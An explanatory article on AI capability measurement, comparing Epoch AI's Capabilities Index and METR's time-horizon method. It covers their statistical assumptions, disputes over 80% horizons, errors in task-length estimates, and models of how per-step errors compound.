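A link function is the assumed curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. The ECI uses the logistic function. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 88% and 98% on one benchmark. The next table shows the size of each improvement under four link functions. The units differ between rows, so only the ratios in the last column can be compared across rows.

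| Link function | From 50% to 88% | From 88% to 98% | Second step divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.99 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| Cumulative normal (from the bell curve) | 1.17 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Straight line from 0% to 100% | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Asymmetric curve, e^(−e^(−x)) | 1.69 | 1.84 | 1.09 |

The same scores show nearly steady progress in the first row, a slowdown in the next two and a slight acceleration in the last. This is the basis of a serious objection to the ECI, which is that the scores rank the models but the link function determines how far apart they are.

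Overlapping benchmarks do provide some evidence about which curve is right. If the three models are also tested on a harder benchmark, and both benchmarks follow the assumed curve, the ratio of the second step to the first should be the same on each, apart from noise. With enough precise scores, analysts could reject curves that fail this test.

So far the scores aren't precise enough to show which function relates them to capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaced the logistic function with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the line fitted about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864 for the logistic. Yet under the logistic function, going from 80% to 90% is twice as large an improvement as going from 50% to 60%, while under the straight line the two are equal.

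The choice between these two curves probably affects the gap between neighbouring models more than the long-run trend. A model near the ceiling of one benchmark is often in the middle range of another, where the curves have similar shapes.

The objection becomes stronger if each benchmark can have its own curve. Capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 could then become 1, 2 and 10 if we redrew every benchmark's curve so that a model at 10 got the score that a model at 3 got before. The predicted scores would all stay the same, so the scores alone determine only a ranking. Versions of IRT that don't assume a particular curve, such as Mokken scaling, can provide only a ranking.

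The ECI avoids this by assuming that all benchmark curves have the same shape and differ only in position and slope. There are good reasons to doubt this. A benchmark with only very easy and very hard questions would have a flat stretch in the middle, where models have solved the easy questions but can't yet solve the hard ones. Faulty questions, like those in SWE-bench Verified, can make a curve level off well below 100%. The assumption may be a reasonable approximation, but any claim that the ECI is rising in a straight line, or bending upward, depends on it.

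### What a point on the index means

Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that, in theory, a 10-point gain on the ECI should be as "impressive" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about don't necessarily rise in proportion to the ECI. When it launched the index, for example, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Under the formula, a 10-point gain has a more exact meaning than "impressive". It multiplies a model's odds by e^(10·α), which is about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. On any one benchmark, this factor is the same everywhere on the scale because the formula assumes it is, so this doesn't answer the objection about the link function. Epoch AI's warning about other quantities answers part of the criticism, because Epoch AI doesn't claim that models' usefulness rises in a straight line. But Epoch AI also treats a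 steeper slope as a sign of faster progress, which is valid only if the index is an interval scale.

Chess ratings use almost the same mathematics. In the Elo system, the expected result of player A against player B is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings and, for simplicity, there are no draws. This is also a logistic function of a difference, with the opponent's rating in place of the benchmark's difficulty. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of about 120 points means odds of 2 to 1.

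The closely related Bradley-Terry model gives each player a strength, s = 10^(R/400), so that

P(A wins) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent, and a player with a strength of zero would always lose. Strength is therefore measured on a ratio scale. The ECI lacks this property partly because its slopes differ between benchmarks. If the slopes were equal, as in the Rasch version of IRT, a given gain in capability would multiply the odds by the same factor on every benchmark.

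Elo ratings also assume a curve, but one that is easier to test. If player A's odds against B are 3 to 1 and B's odds against C are 2 to 1, then A's odds against C should be 6 to 1, and A and C can play each other to check. More importantly, being good at chess mostly means winning games, so the odds measure what people want to know.

That is less true of AI models. LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, rates models in a similar way. A model with a 400-point lead would win about ten votes in eleven, but it wouldn't be ten times as useful. Even a Rasch version of the ECI would measure the odds of solving benchmark tasks, not how those odds relate to capability more generally. The ECI doesn't include LMArena's ratings because Epoch AI requires scores between 0 and 1.

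### Sparse data and a single dimension

The ECI combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, but covers only a little over 200 models, whereas developers of a large school exam can try out each question on thousands of students. The typical model also has results on only a minority of the benchmarks. In the data for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, models had results on an average of about seven of the 38 benchmarks.

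Missing scores matter most at the frontier. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and the researchers think the fit somewhat overestimates these benchmarks' difficulty. Scores also aren't missing at random, since developers may publish only their best results. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running some benchmarks itself and by using independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results.

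Treating a whole benchmark as one question also discards information. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, the same questions and answers would count roughly twice as much in the index. Using results for individual questions would avoid this, and Epoch AI did so for a separate mathematics index, which estimates a difficulty and a slope for each question. But these results aren't available for many benchmarks, so an index that required them would cover a narrower range of tasks.

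The other simplification is that each model has only one capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The paper also cites an earlier analysis of essentially the same data, in which two dimensions explained most of the variation. One was general capability, and the other separated out models that were strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

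A model's ECI score therefore depends partly on which benchmarks the index includes. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows this by keeping the estimated difficulties and slopes but recalculating capability from benchmarks in a single field. A model can score 160 in mathematics but 155 overall, for instance. If new benchmarks increasingly came from one field, models strong in that field would rise on the general index even if their other abilities stayed the same.

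Adding dimensions to an index makes its estimates harder to determine. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) separates fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out tasks with some independence), and older question-answering tests. It also places groups of humans on these scales, whereas the ECI measures difficulty only relative to other AI models. Four of its ten runs reached a second solution, which ranked the human groups slightly differently and shifted, by months or years, the dates when AI models would overtake them.

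## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

An ECI score of 150 means little except in comparison with other ECI scores, while a time horizon of two hours refers to an amount of human work. METR gets this more familiar unit by giving the same tasks to people and AI models. Its coverage is narrower, however, because it can use only tasks whose length it has measured or estimated, while Epoch AI can combine dozens of existing benchmarks.

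The method also works only if tasks that take people longer are harder for AI models. This isn't obvious, since computers do many things in a second that would take people weeks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that longer tasks are harder because models often seem to have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. On METR's tasks, the time human experts needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

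### From timed tasks to a trend line

Most published analysis uses Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR released in January 2026. *METR Time Horizons* explains that this version added longer tasks to the original set and dropped flawed ones. Its 228 tasks come from three suites. SWAA has 66 tasks, most of which take people less than a minute. HCAST has 157 tasks, which take from about a minute to many hours, in fields such as software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench has five machine-learning research tasks, each about a day's work.

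*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR runs the tasks. Each task has written instructions, for example to train a classifier, and a program that checks whether the result passes. People and AI models get the same instructions, and the same program checks their results.

METR first times skilled professionals on each task, typically over about four attempts. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours count as two hours, rather than the ordinary average of 2.5. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

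Each AI model then attempts each task several times, usually eight, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR ignores how long the model takes, so the two hours in a two-hour horizon are a person's working time, and the model usually finishes much sooner.

To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

P = σ(β·(log h − log t))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and P is 50%.

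METR chooses the h and β that make the model's results most probable. The tasks fall into 79 families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so sixteen similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones. METR computes the confidence interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve to each sample.

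Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the frontier models' horizons:

log₂ h = a + D/d

where D is the release date and d is the doubling time. Release dates play no part before this step, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. The logistic curve therefore doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially, and they could have followed some other path on the same tasks.

### A worked example

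Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6. A 15-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the log-odds are 1.2 and the chance of success is 77%. For a four-hour task, two doublings above the horizon, the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance is 23%.

An 80% chance corresponds to log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 halvings, so the model's 80% horizon is 60 / 2^2.3, or about 12 minutes. For any success rate p, the formula is

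h_p = h / 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

If the slope were 1.2 instead, the 80% horizon would be 27 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ considerably in how reliably they complete shorter tasks.

A simple theory of why long tasks are hard is that a model runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. Its chance of success on a task of length t would then be 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of h. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which is less than a fifth. By that estimate, GPT-5 failed short tasks more often than it would if the risk were constant, probably in part because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

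### The measured horizons

The next table gives estimates for some well-known models. METR changed its tasks twice over this period and corrected its fitting procedure once, so small differences between rows mean little.

| AI model | Release | Tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Original | a few seconds at most | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.1 | 4 min | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Original | about 1 h | about 15 min |
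| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Original | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Original | 4 h 49 min (95% interval 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1.1, corrected | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | 1.1, corrected | at least 16 h | about 4 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | November 2026 | about a working week | |

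*The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam) gives the 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which attributes it to a report in The Information.

METR explains the March 2026 correction in a note on modelling assumptions by Alexander Barry. The earlier procedure included a penalty on large values of β, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Most of METR's tasks are shorter than the strongest models' horizons, and a shallower curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

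The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 11 times the lower end. In METR's note on the limitations of time horizons, Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, writes that he doesn't know whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

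The results also depend on how human times are calculated. Kwa estimates that using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would raise average human times by about 25%. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, since a person giving up after three hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. METR leaves those attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Either choice is defensible, but "two hours of human work" means two hours under METR's rules, for the kind of professional METR recruited.

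### The dispute over 80% horizons

Someone who wants to delegate work to an AI model usually needs it to succeed more than half the time. An 80% horizon seems more relevant to that decision, but it is harder to estimate from METR's data.

The fitted curve has only two parameters, so results on long tasks affect the estimate for short ones. Suppose a successor to the model in the worked example performs equally well on short tasks but solves more of the very long ones. The fit might raise h to 90 minutes and lower β to 0.45. The 80% horizon would then fall from about 12 minutes to 11, even though the successor was no worse at anything. Kwa recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one. He also estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones among them.

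Jonas Moss (2026) raised a different objection in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Moss re-analysed METR's results with a form of item response theory (IRT) in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. An 80% horizon can then have two meanings. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length.

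A small calculation shows why they differ. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty among tasks of the same length. If half of those tasks are easier than average by two units of log-odds and half are harder by two, the model would solve 97% of the easier tasks but only 35% of the harder ones, or 66% overall. Randomly chosen tasks would have to be shorter for the model to solve 80% of them. The effect disappears at 50%, because the success rates on the easier and harder tasks would then be 88% and 12%, which still average 50%.

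Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a typical 80% horizon of about 21 minutes and a marginal 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes. METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR was calculating something close to the typical horizon and overstating practical capability by roughly a factor of ten.

METR staff replied that their method was closer to the marginal definition. They fit the curve to all tasks of a given length, both easy and hard, so variation in difficulty already flattens it and shortens the 80% horizon. In the example above, METR would fit its curve to a success rate of 66%, not 80%. Moss accepted that calling METR's horizons "typical" had been wrong, but still held that they don't exactly match the marginal definition either.

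METR seems to be right on the main point, but this doesn't settle what the 80% horizon is. For one model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's estimate was 42 minutes, while Moss's typical estimate was about 110 minutes and Moss's marginal estimate was about 5. A statistician who works with METR had also fitted a marginal version, which gave recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suggested that this differed from Moss's result because of the tasks whose lengths were estimated rather than timed with humans. Moss's fit treated errors in those estimates as real variation in difficulty, which would make the marginal horizon too short.

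METR's own checks also suggest that its published 80% horizons are more likely too short than too long. Fitting other reasonable curves as much as doubled the horizons for recent models. The published figures therefore seem unlikely to be ten times too long, though it would not be surprising if they were off by a factor of two in either direction.

### Too few long tasks

No task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes more than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that most tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. When a model can do most of the tasks, a few results determine where its curve crosses 50%.

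METR has measured human times for only about five of the 30 longest tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. It compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, and judged that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Even a measured time from a single person was within a factor of three of the true length in only about 80% of cases.

The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated, just as the top scorer on a noisy exam was often partly lucky, so these errors don't simply cancel at the top of the range. A model that solves such a task gets credit for more human work than the task requires.

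METR's note recalculates the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 under several other assumptions.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count all attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes | about 9 h |
| Use the same slope for every AI model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out the public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out the public tasks and adjust for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

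In the second row, the model's horizon falls by three hours even though its results improve. This happens because the logistic fit heavily penalises failures on easy tasks. If a steep curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success, a failure is penalised ten times as much as a failure on a task with a 50% chance. A few careless failures on very short tasks therefore push the fit towards a shallow curve, which reaches 50% only at longer task lengths. With those failures removed, the curve can be steeper and the horizon shorter.

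To adjust for errors in task lengths, METR added more random error, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. The technique is reasonable, but it extends a trend beyond the data. METR could not rule out a true reduction in frontier models' horizons of anywhere between 0% and 60%.

Leaving out the public tasks lowers the estimate a lot, for a different reason. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, including all five in RE-Bench. On four of those five, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Claude Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimization tasks elsewhere. METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

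All these changes lower the estimate, although most of the resulting estimates stay within METR's wide confidence interval. A horizon of 7 or 8 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 seems at least as plausible as the published 12. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of the statistical choices. ErnestScribbler found that including uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%.

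These problems barely affect the trend since 2019, in which task lengths grew from seconds to hours, but they matter more for estimates of the recent pace. According to Kwa, his METR colleague Tom Cunningham warned that a systematic error in the lengths of the longest tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

In November 2026, METR addressed the shortage of long tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In the full title, the researchers add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks. In one open-ended task, AI models designed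 evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful.

METR needs longer tasks to place a model such as GPT-6 Astra on the chart. But to the extent that METR has estimated the lengths of these tasks instead of timing people, the new horizons have the same weakness as the old ones near the top. Timing several people on each week-long task would be slow and very expensive, so this problem will probably get worse as models improve.

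### Equal multiples of time and equal steps in difficulty

METR's logistic formula assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's results for 26 AI models.

They replaced the straight-line relationship between task length and difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The curve could take almost any shape as long as difficulty never fell with task length, and it was the same for all the AI models. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. For example, a task that takes people 20 minutes was hardly more difficult for AI models than one that takes 3.

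Suppose, hypothetically, that each doubling of task length adds 0.1 units of difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, but one unit above 30 minutes. A model then needs to gain only about 0.4 units of ability to raise its horizon from 2 to 30 minutes, which is almost four doublings. Another fifteenfold rise, from 30 minutes to 7.5 hours, takes almost four units.

A flexible curve always fits existing data at least as well as a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs by cross-validation. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted results on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested on every group. They kept each family within one group so that the curves would not be fitted to near-copies of the test tasks.

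They judged the predictions with four scores. Two measured how accurate the predicted probabilities were. The other two tested the 50% and 80% horizons directly, by penalizing failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. They calculated each score with three weightings, making 12 comparisons. One weighting gave every task equal influence, another gave every task family equal influence, and the third was a compromise between the two.

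The spline did better on all 12 measures than a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model, which had itself done better than METR's usual version on 11 of them. A second, more elaborate fit also did better than the same-slope curve on all 12. It used the same kind of spline but also gave each task its own difficulty, as in IRT, and allowed for similarities within families.

The second fit also allowed repeated attempts at a task to be correlated, which matters because eight correlated attempts provide less information than eight independent ones. An AI model's attempts at a given task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that the standard curve would predict if attempts were independent.

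The 12 comparisons reuse the same tasks and predictions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Much of the improvement also came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. The flat region is therefore a good reason to distrust apparent leaps among models from 2023 and 2024, but it is little help in judging the leap from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6.

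Nguyen and Fithian's second fit gives each AI model an ability score in log-odds, which they convert to minutes with the curved relationship to get a new time horizon. Surprisingly, when they skipped that conversion and only rescaled the scores to METR's chart, the result matched METR's original series almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996, and more closely than their new time horizons did.

An AI model's estimated ability depends on its results on every task. Most of these tasks lie outside the flat region, or are too easy or too hard for that model to reveal the region's shape, so METR's simpler formula estimates ability almost correctly. But it then converts ability to minutes with a straight line, even where the relationship is flat. For GPT-4-era models, METR's chart may therefore show ability more accurately than time.

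This supports METR's trend in one respect, because the steady rise on a logarithmic axis doesn't depend on the exact conversion to minutes. But it isn't independent confirmation, because both series come from the same results and the rescaling used two constants chosen to make them match as closely as possible. The agreement concerns the shape of the trend, so it can't show that the horizons are right in minutes. The abilities also depend on the logistic link function, which raises the same doubts about whether equal differences represent equal amounts of capability.

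Nobody knows what the relationship looks like beyond about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could flatten again or become steeper for longer tasks. If it flattened, a modest improvement in ability could extend a model's horizon from a day to a month. If it became steeper, the horizon could seem to stall even as the model's ability kept rising.

### Task length outside software

METR's tasks are mostly about software and research, where human time predicts difficulty well overall. METR's follow-up study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (Kwa and Cheng, 2025), applied the method to other domains. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use, such as operating a program by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. In its note on limitations, METR attributes this partly to the models' poor perception. A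 person finds a button on a screen without noticeable effort, so the time a person takes doesn't reflect how hard that step is for the model.

A horizon can differ between fields and still be meaningful in each. A more serious problem arises when success in a field hardly depends on task length, because the fitted curve is then almost flat and a tiny change in the results can greatly shift the length at which it crosses 50%. Kwa and Cheng found a low correlation between the time tasks take humans and AI success in video understanding, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and METR questioned whether the measure was sound there.

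Nguyen and Fithian report a similar finding from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., 2026), which used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI performance on labour-market tasks. Task length was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant work. It may still be possible to order the tasks by difficulty for AI models, but ranking them by how long they take humans gives the wrong order.

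Even within software, SWE-Lancer is an exception. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on this benchmark of freelance programming jobs. Price should be a decent proxy for the hours an engineer needs, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why the pattern doesn't appear. Prices may also reflect urgency or a client's budget, which would weaken the correlation, but this is a guess.

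METR's horizons are therefore best read as estimates for self-contained software and research tasks whose results a program can check. Before extending the method to another field, researchers would need to check that the time people take on a task predicts AI success there. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that a different measure might work better for robots, which can struggle with movements that people make in seconds.

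## Why the index grows linearly while task length grows exponentially

METR's formula for the chance of completing a task and Epoch AI's formula for the expected score on a benchmark are almost the same equation:

P = σ(β·(log h − log t))

score = σ(α·(C − D))

Epoch AI and METR both apply a logistic function to the difference between ability and difficulty. Epoch AI's measure of ability is capability, C. METR instead uses the logarithm of the time horizon, h, for ability and the logarithm of task length for difficulty. Epoch AI plots C, but METR reports h in minutes rather than log h. If C and log h measure the same ability, a straight line on Epoch AI's chart must correspond to exponential growth in h.

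### The index and the logarithm of the horizon

As a formula, Epoch AI's rough conversion from the time of the ECI's launch, 5 points to one doubling of METR's time horizon, is

h = h₀·2^((C − C₀)/5)

where h₀ is the horizon of a model with an index score of C₀. At 14 points a year, the index gains the equivalent of 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. METR's estimate of the recent doubling time is about 3.5 months, which is fairly close for two organisations that used different sets of tasks.

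Anthropic computes its own version of the index, which adds results from its internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* compares values read off Anthropic's plot with the logarithm of METR's 50% horizons and reports an R² above 0.99. Such figures are easy to over-interpret, because any two measures that rise steadily over the same years will correlate strongly, as a child's height and vocabulary do. A harder test would check whether models ahead of the trend on one chart are equally far ahead on the other.

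Like METR, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates capabilities without assuming how they change over time, so neither scale has the trend built into it.

The raw score on METR's tasks, meaning the plain percentage that a model completes, gives much the same picture as the logarithm of the horizon. Each extra 6 percentage points goes with about one doubling. Simple arithmetic suggests a similar figure. Suppose METR's tasks ran from two seconds to 30 hours, which is nearly 16 doublings, and METR had spread them evenly over those doublings. Each doubling would then contain about 6% of the tasks. (The real spread is less even, and the relationship bends at a score of about 25%, near the point where the very short tasks run out.)

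METR's choice of tasks determines the shape of the raw score, but it doesn't by itself make the horizons double. Imagine a different suite with 30 tasks that take 1 hour, 2 hours and so on up to 30, and suppose each model completes every task up to its horizon and none beyond. Models with horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours would score 3%, 7%, 13%, 27% and 53%. The raw score now grows exponentially, and the horizons still double each time.

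### How errors accumulate over many steps

A steady gain in ability can multiply task length because long tasks have many steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and can't repair a mistake. It completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half and taking logarithms gives the 50% length:

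n = ln 2 / (−ln p)

When p is close to 1, −ln p is almost equal to the error rate, 1 − p, so n is about 0.69 / (1 − p), and halving the error rate doubles the length.

| Step accuracy | Errors per 1,000 steps | Log-odds of a correct step | 50% length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 4.60 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 5.29 | 138 |
| 99.75% | 2.5 | 5.99 | 277 |
| 99.875% | 1.25 | 6.68 | 554 |

With each improvement, the length of task this model can complete doubles, and the log-odds of getting a step right rise by 0.69. But on a test of single steps, its accuracy rises by half a percentage point, then a quarter, then an eighth, so it would seem to have almost stopped improving.

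This connects the two charts, because a steady rise in the ECI produces a steady rise in log-odds on any one benchmark. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.14, which lies between WeirdML's 0.08 and ARC-AGI's 0.21, a 5-point gain adds 0.7 to the log-odds. If single steps in a task behaved like questions on that benchmark, a 5-point gain would double task length, which matches what Epoch AI found. This match may be a coincidence, since nobody has measured the slope for the steps in METR's tasks.

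Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's results, assuming a constant risk of failure per minute of human work rather than per step. A model's 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. A model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The theory doesn't depend on what counts as a step, because one 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks together.

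If the failure rate halves every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months at any success rate. METR did find nearly identical doubling times for its 50% and 80% horizons, at 212 and 213 days. Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's two-parameter curve, although he made no formal statistical comparison.

The human results fitted a constant failure rate less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, which would predict about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better at repairing their mistakes. Or the curve may combine people of different abilities, since the more able ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

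### Where a constant error rate fails

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived the same formula for steps and then tested how models perform over many steps. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so failures came from errors in carrying out the steps.

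All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. For a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier answers, making them all correct or inserting a chosen share of errors. Some models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even with a perfect record, which suggests the length of the text was part of the problem. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suspect it happens because models learn in training to continue whatever pattern they are given. Larger models handled long text better but still showed self-conditioning.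 The reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column below gives the constant step accuracy that would produce each length.

| AI model | Steps in one turn | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
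| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The implied per-step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, but GPT-5's length is 18 times that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is good evidence that small differences per step can become large differences in length. It is weaker evidence about METR's tasks, where a model can choose between plans, test its work and fix errors. A model that catches and fixes half its mistakes effectively halves its error rate, so part of the growth in horizons could come from models getting better at fixing their mistakes.

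On METR's tasks, the failure rate at first seemed to fall as a task went on. Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve,

P = e^(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the length scale and k describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is lower and rises if k is higher. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically around 0.6, and the human value was about 0.37. In February 2026 Ord withdrew his constant-rate hypothesis on this evidence in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

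A problem he noted in 2025 suggests that he may have given it up too soon. Suppose a model has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and four hours on the other half. It would complete about 55% of one-hour tasks, 38% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 55% at one hour would give 30% at two hours and 9% at four. The failure rate is constant on every task, but it seems to fall as tasks get longer because the easier kind makes up a growing share of the successes.

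*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that neither a Weibull curve nor one of METR's type can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated attempts give more information. If the rate is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single attempt at a two-hour task. If both succeed more often than that, the rate probably rises.

Zhao found such a rise for all five of the strongest models in METR's original data, and for three of the five in the newer data that allowed the most careful version of the test. But the result disappeared in the newer data when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one, which METR's data can't confirm. No model showed clear evidence of a falling rate.

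We therefore still don't know how the failure rate changes during a task. This matters a lot for horizons at high reliability, but much less for the shape of the trend. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve than under METR's, and the data don't strongly favour either curve. But if k stays the same from model to model, horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor, and Hamilton's estimates of k changed little as models improved. With a k of 0.6, a model would have to cut its failure rate by only 34%, instead of 50%, to double its horizon.

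These theories show how task length grows exponentially when failure rates fall by a similar percentage each year, but none of them explains why failure rates have fallen that way.

### Harder tasks take people exponentially longer

The exponential could also come from the human completion times METR uses to measure task length. Some tasks take people a long time because they are hard to work out, not because they have many steps. An adult who remembers the multiplication tables answers 7 × 8 in a second, while a child who doesn't may need a minute. A question from a doctoral exam in mathematics could take the same adult weeks of study.

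Psychologists have found that the times people take on test questions roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. A common way to model them is

ln T = difficulty − ability + noise

where T is the completion time. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time by about 2.7, and a person who is one unit less able takes about 2.7 times as long on every question.

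In METR's timings, too, people who complete the same task differ more by a ratio than by a fixed number of minutes. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as hired contractors on tasks from METR's own code. A task rated at two hours could have been rated at one hour or four if METR had recruited different people.

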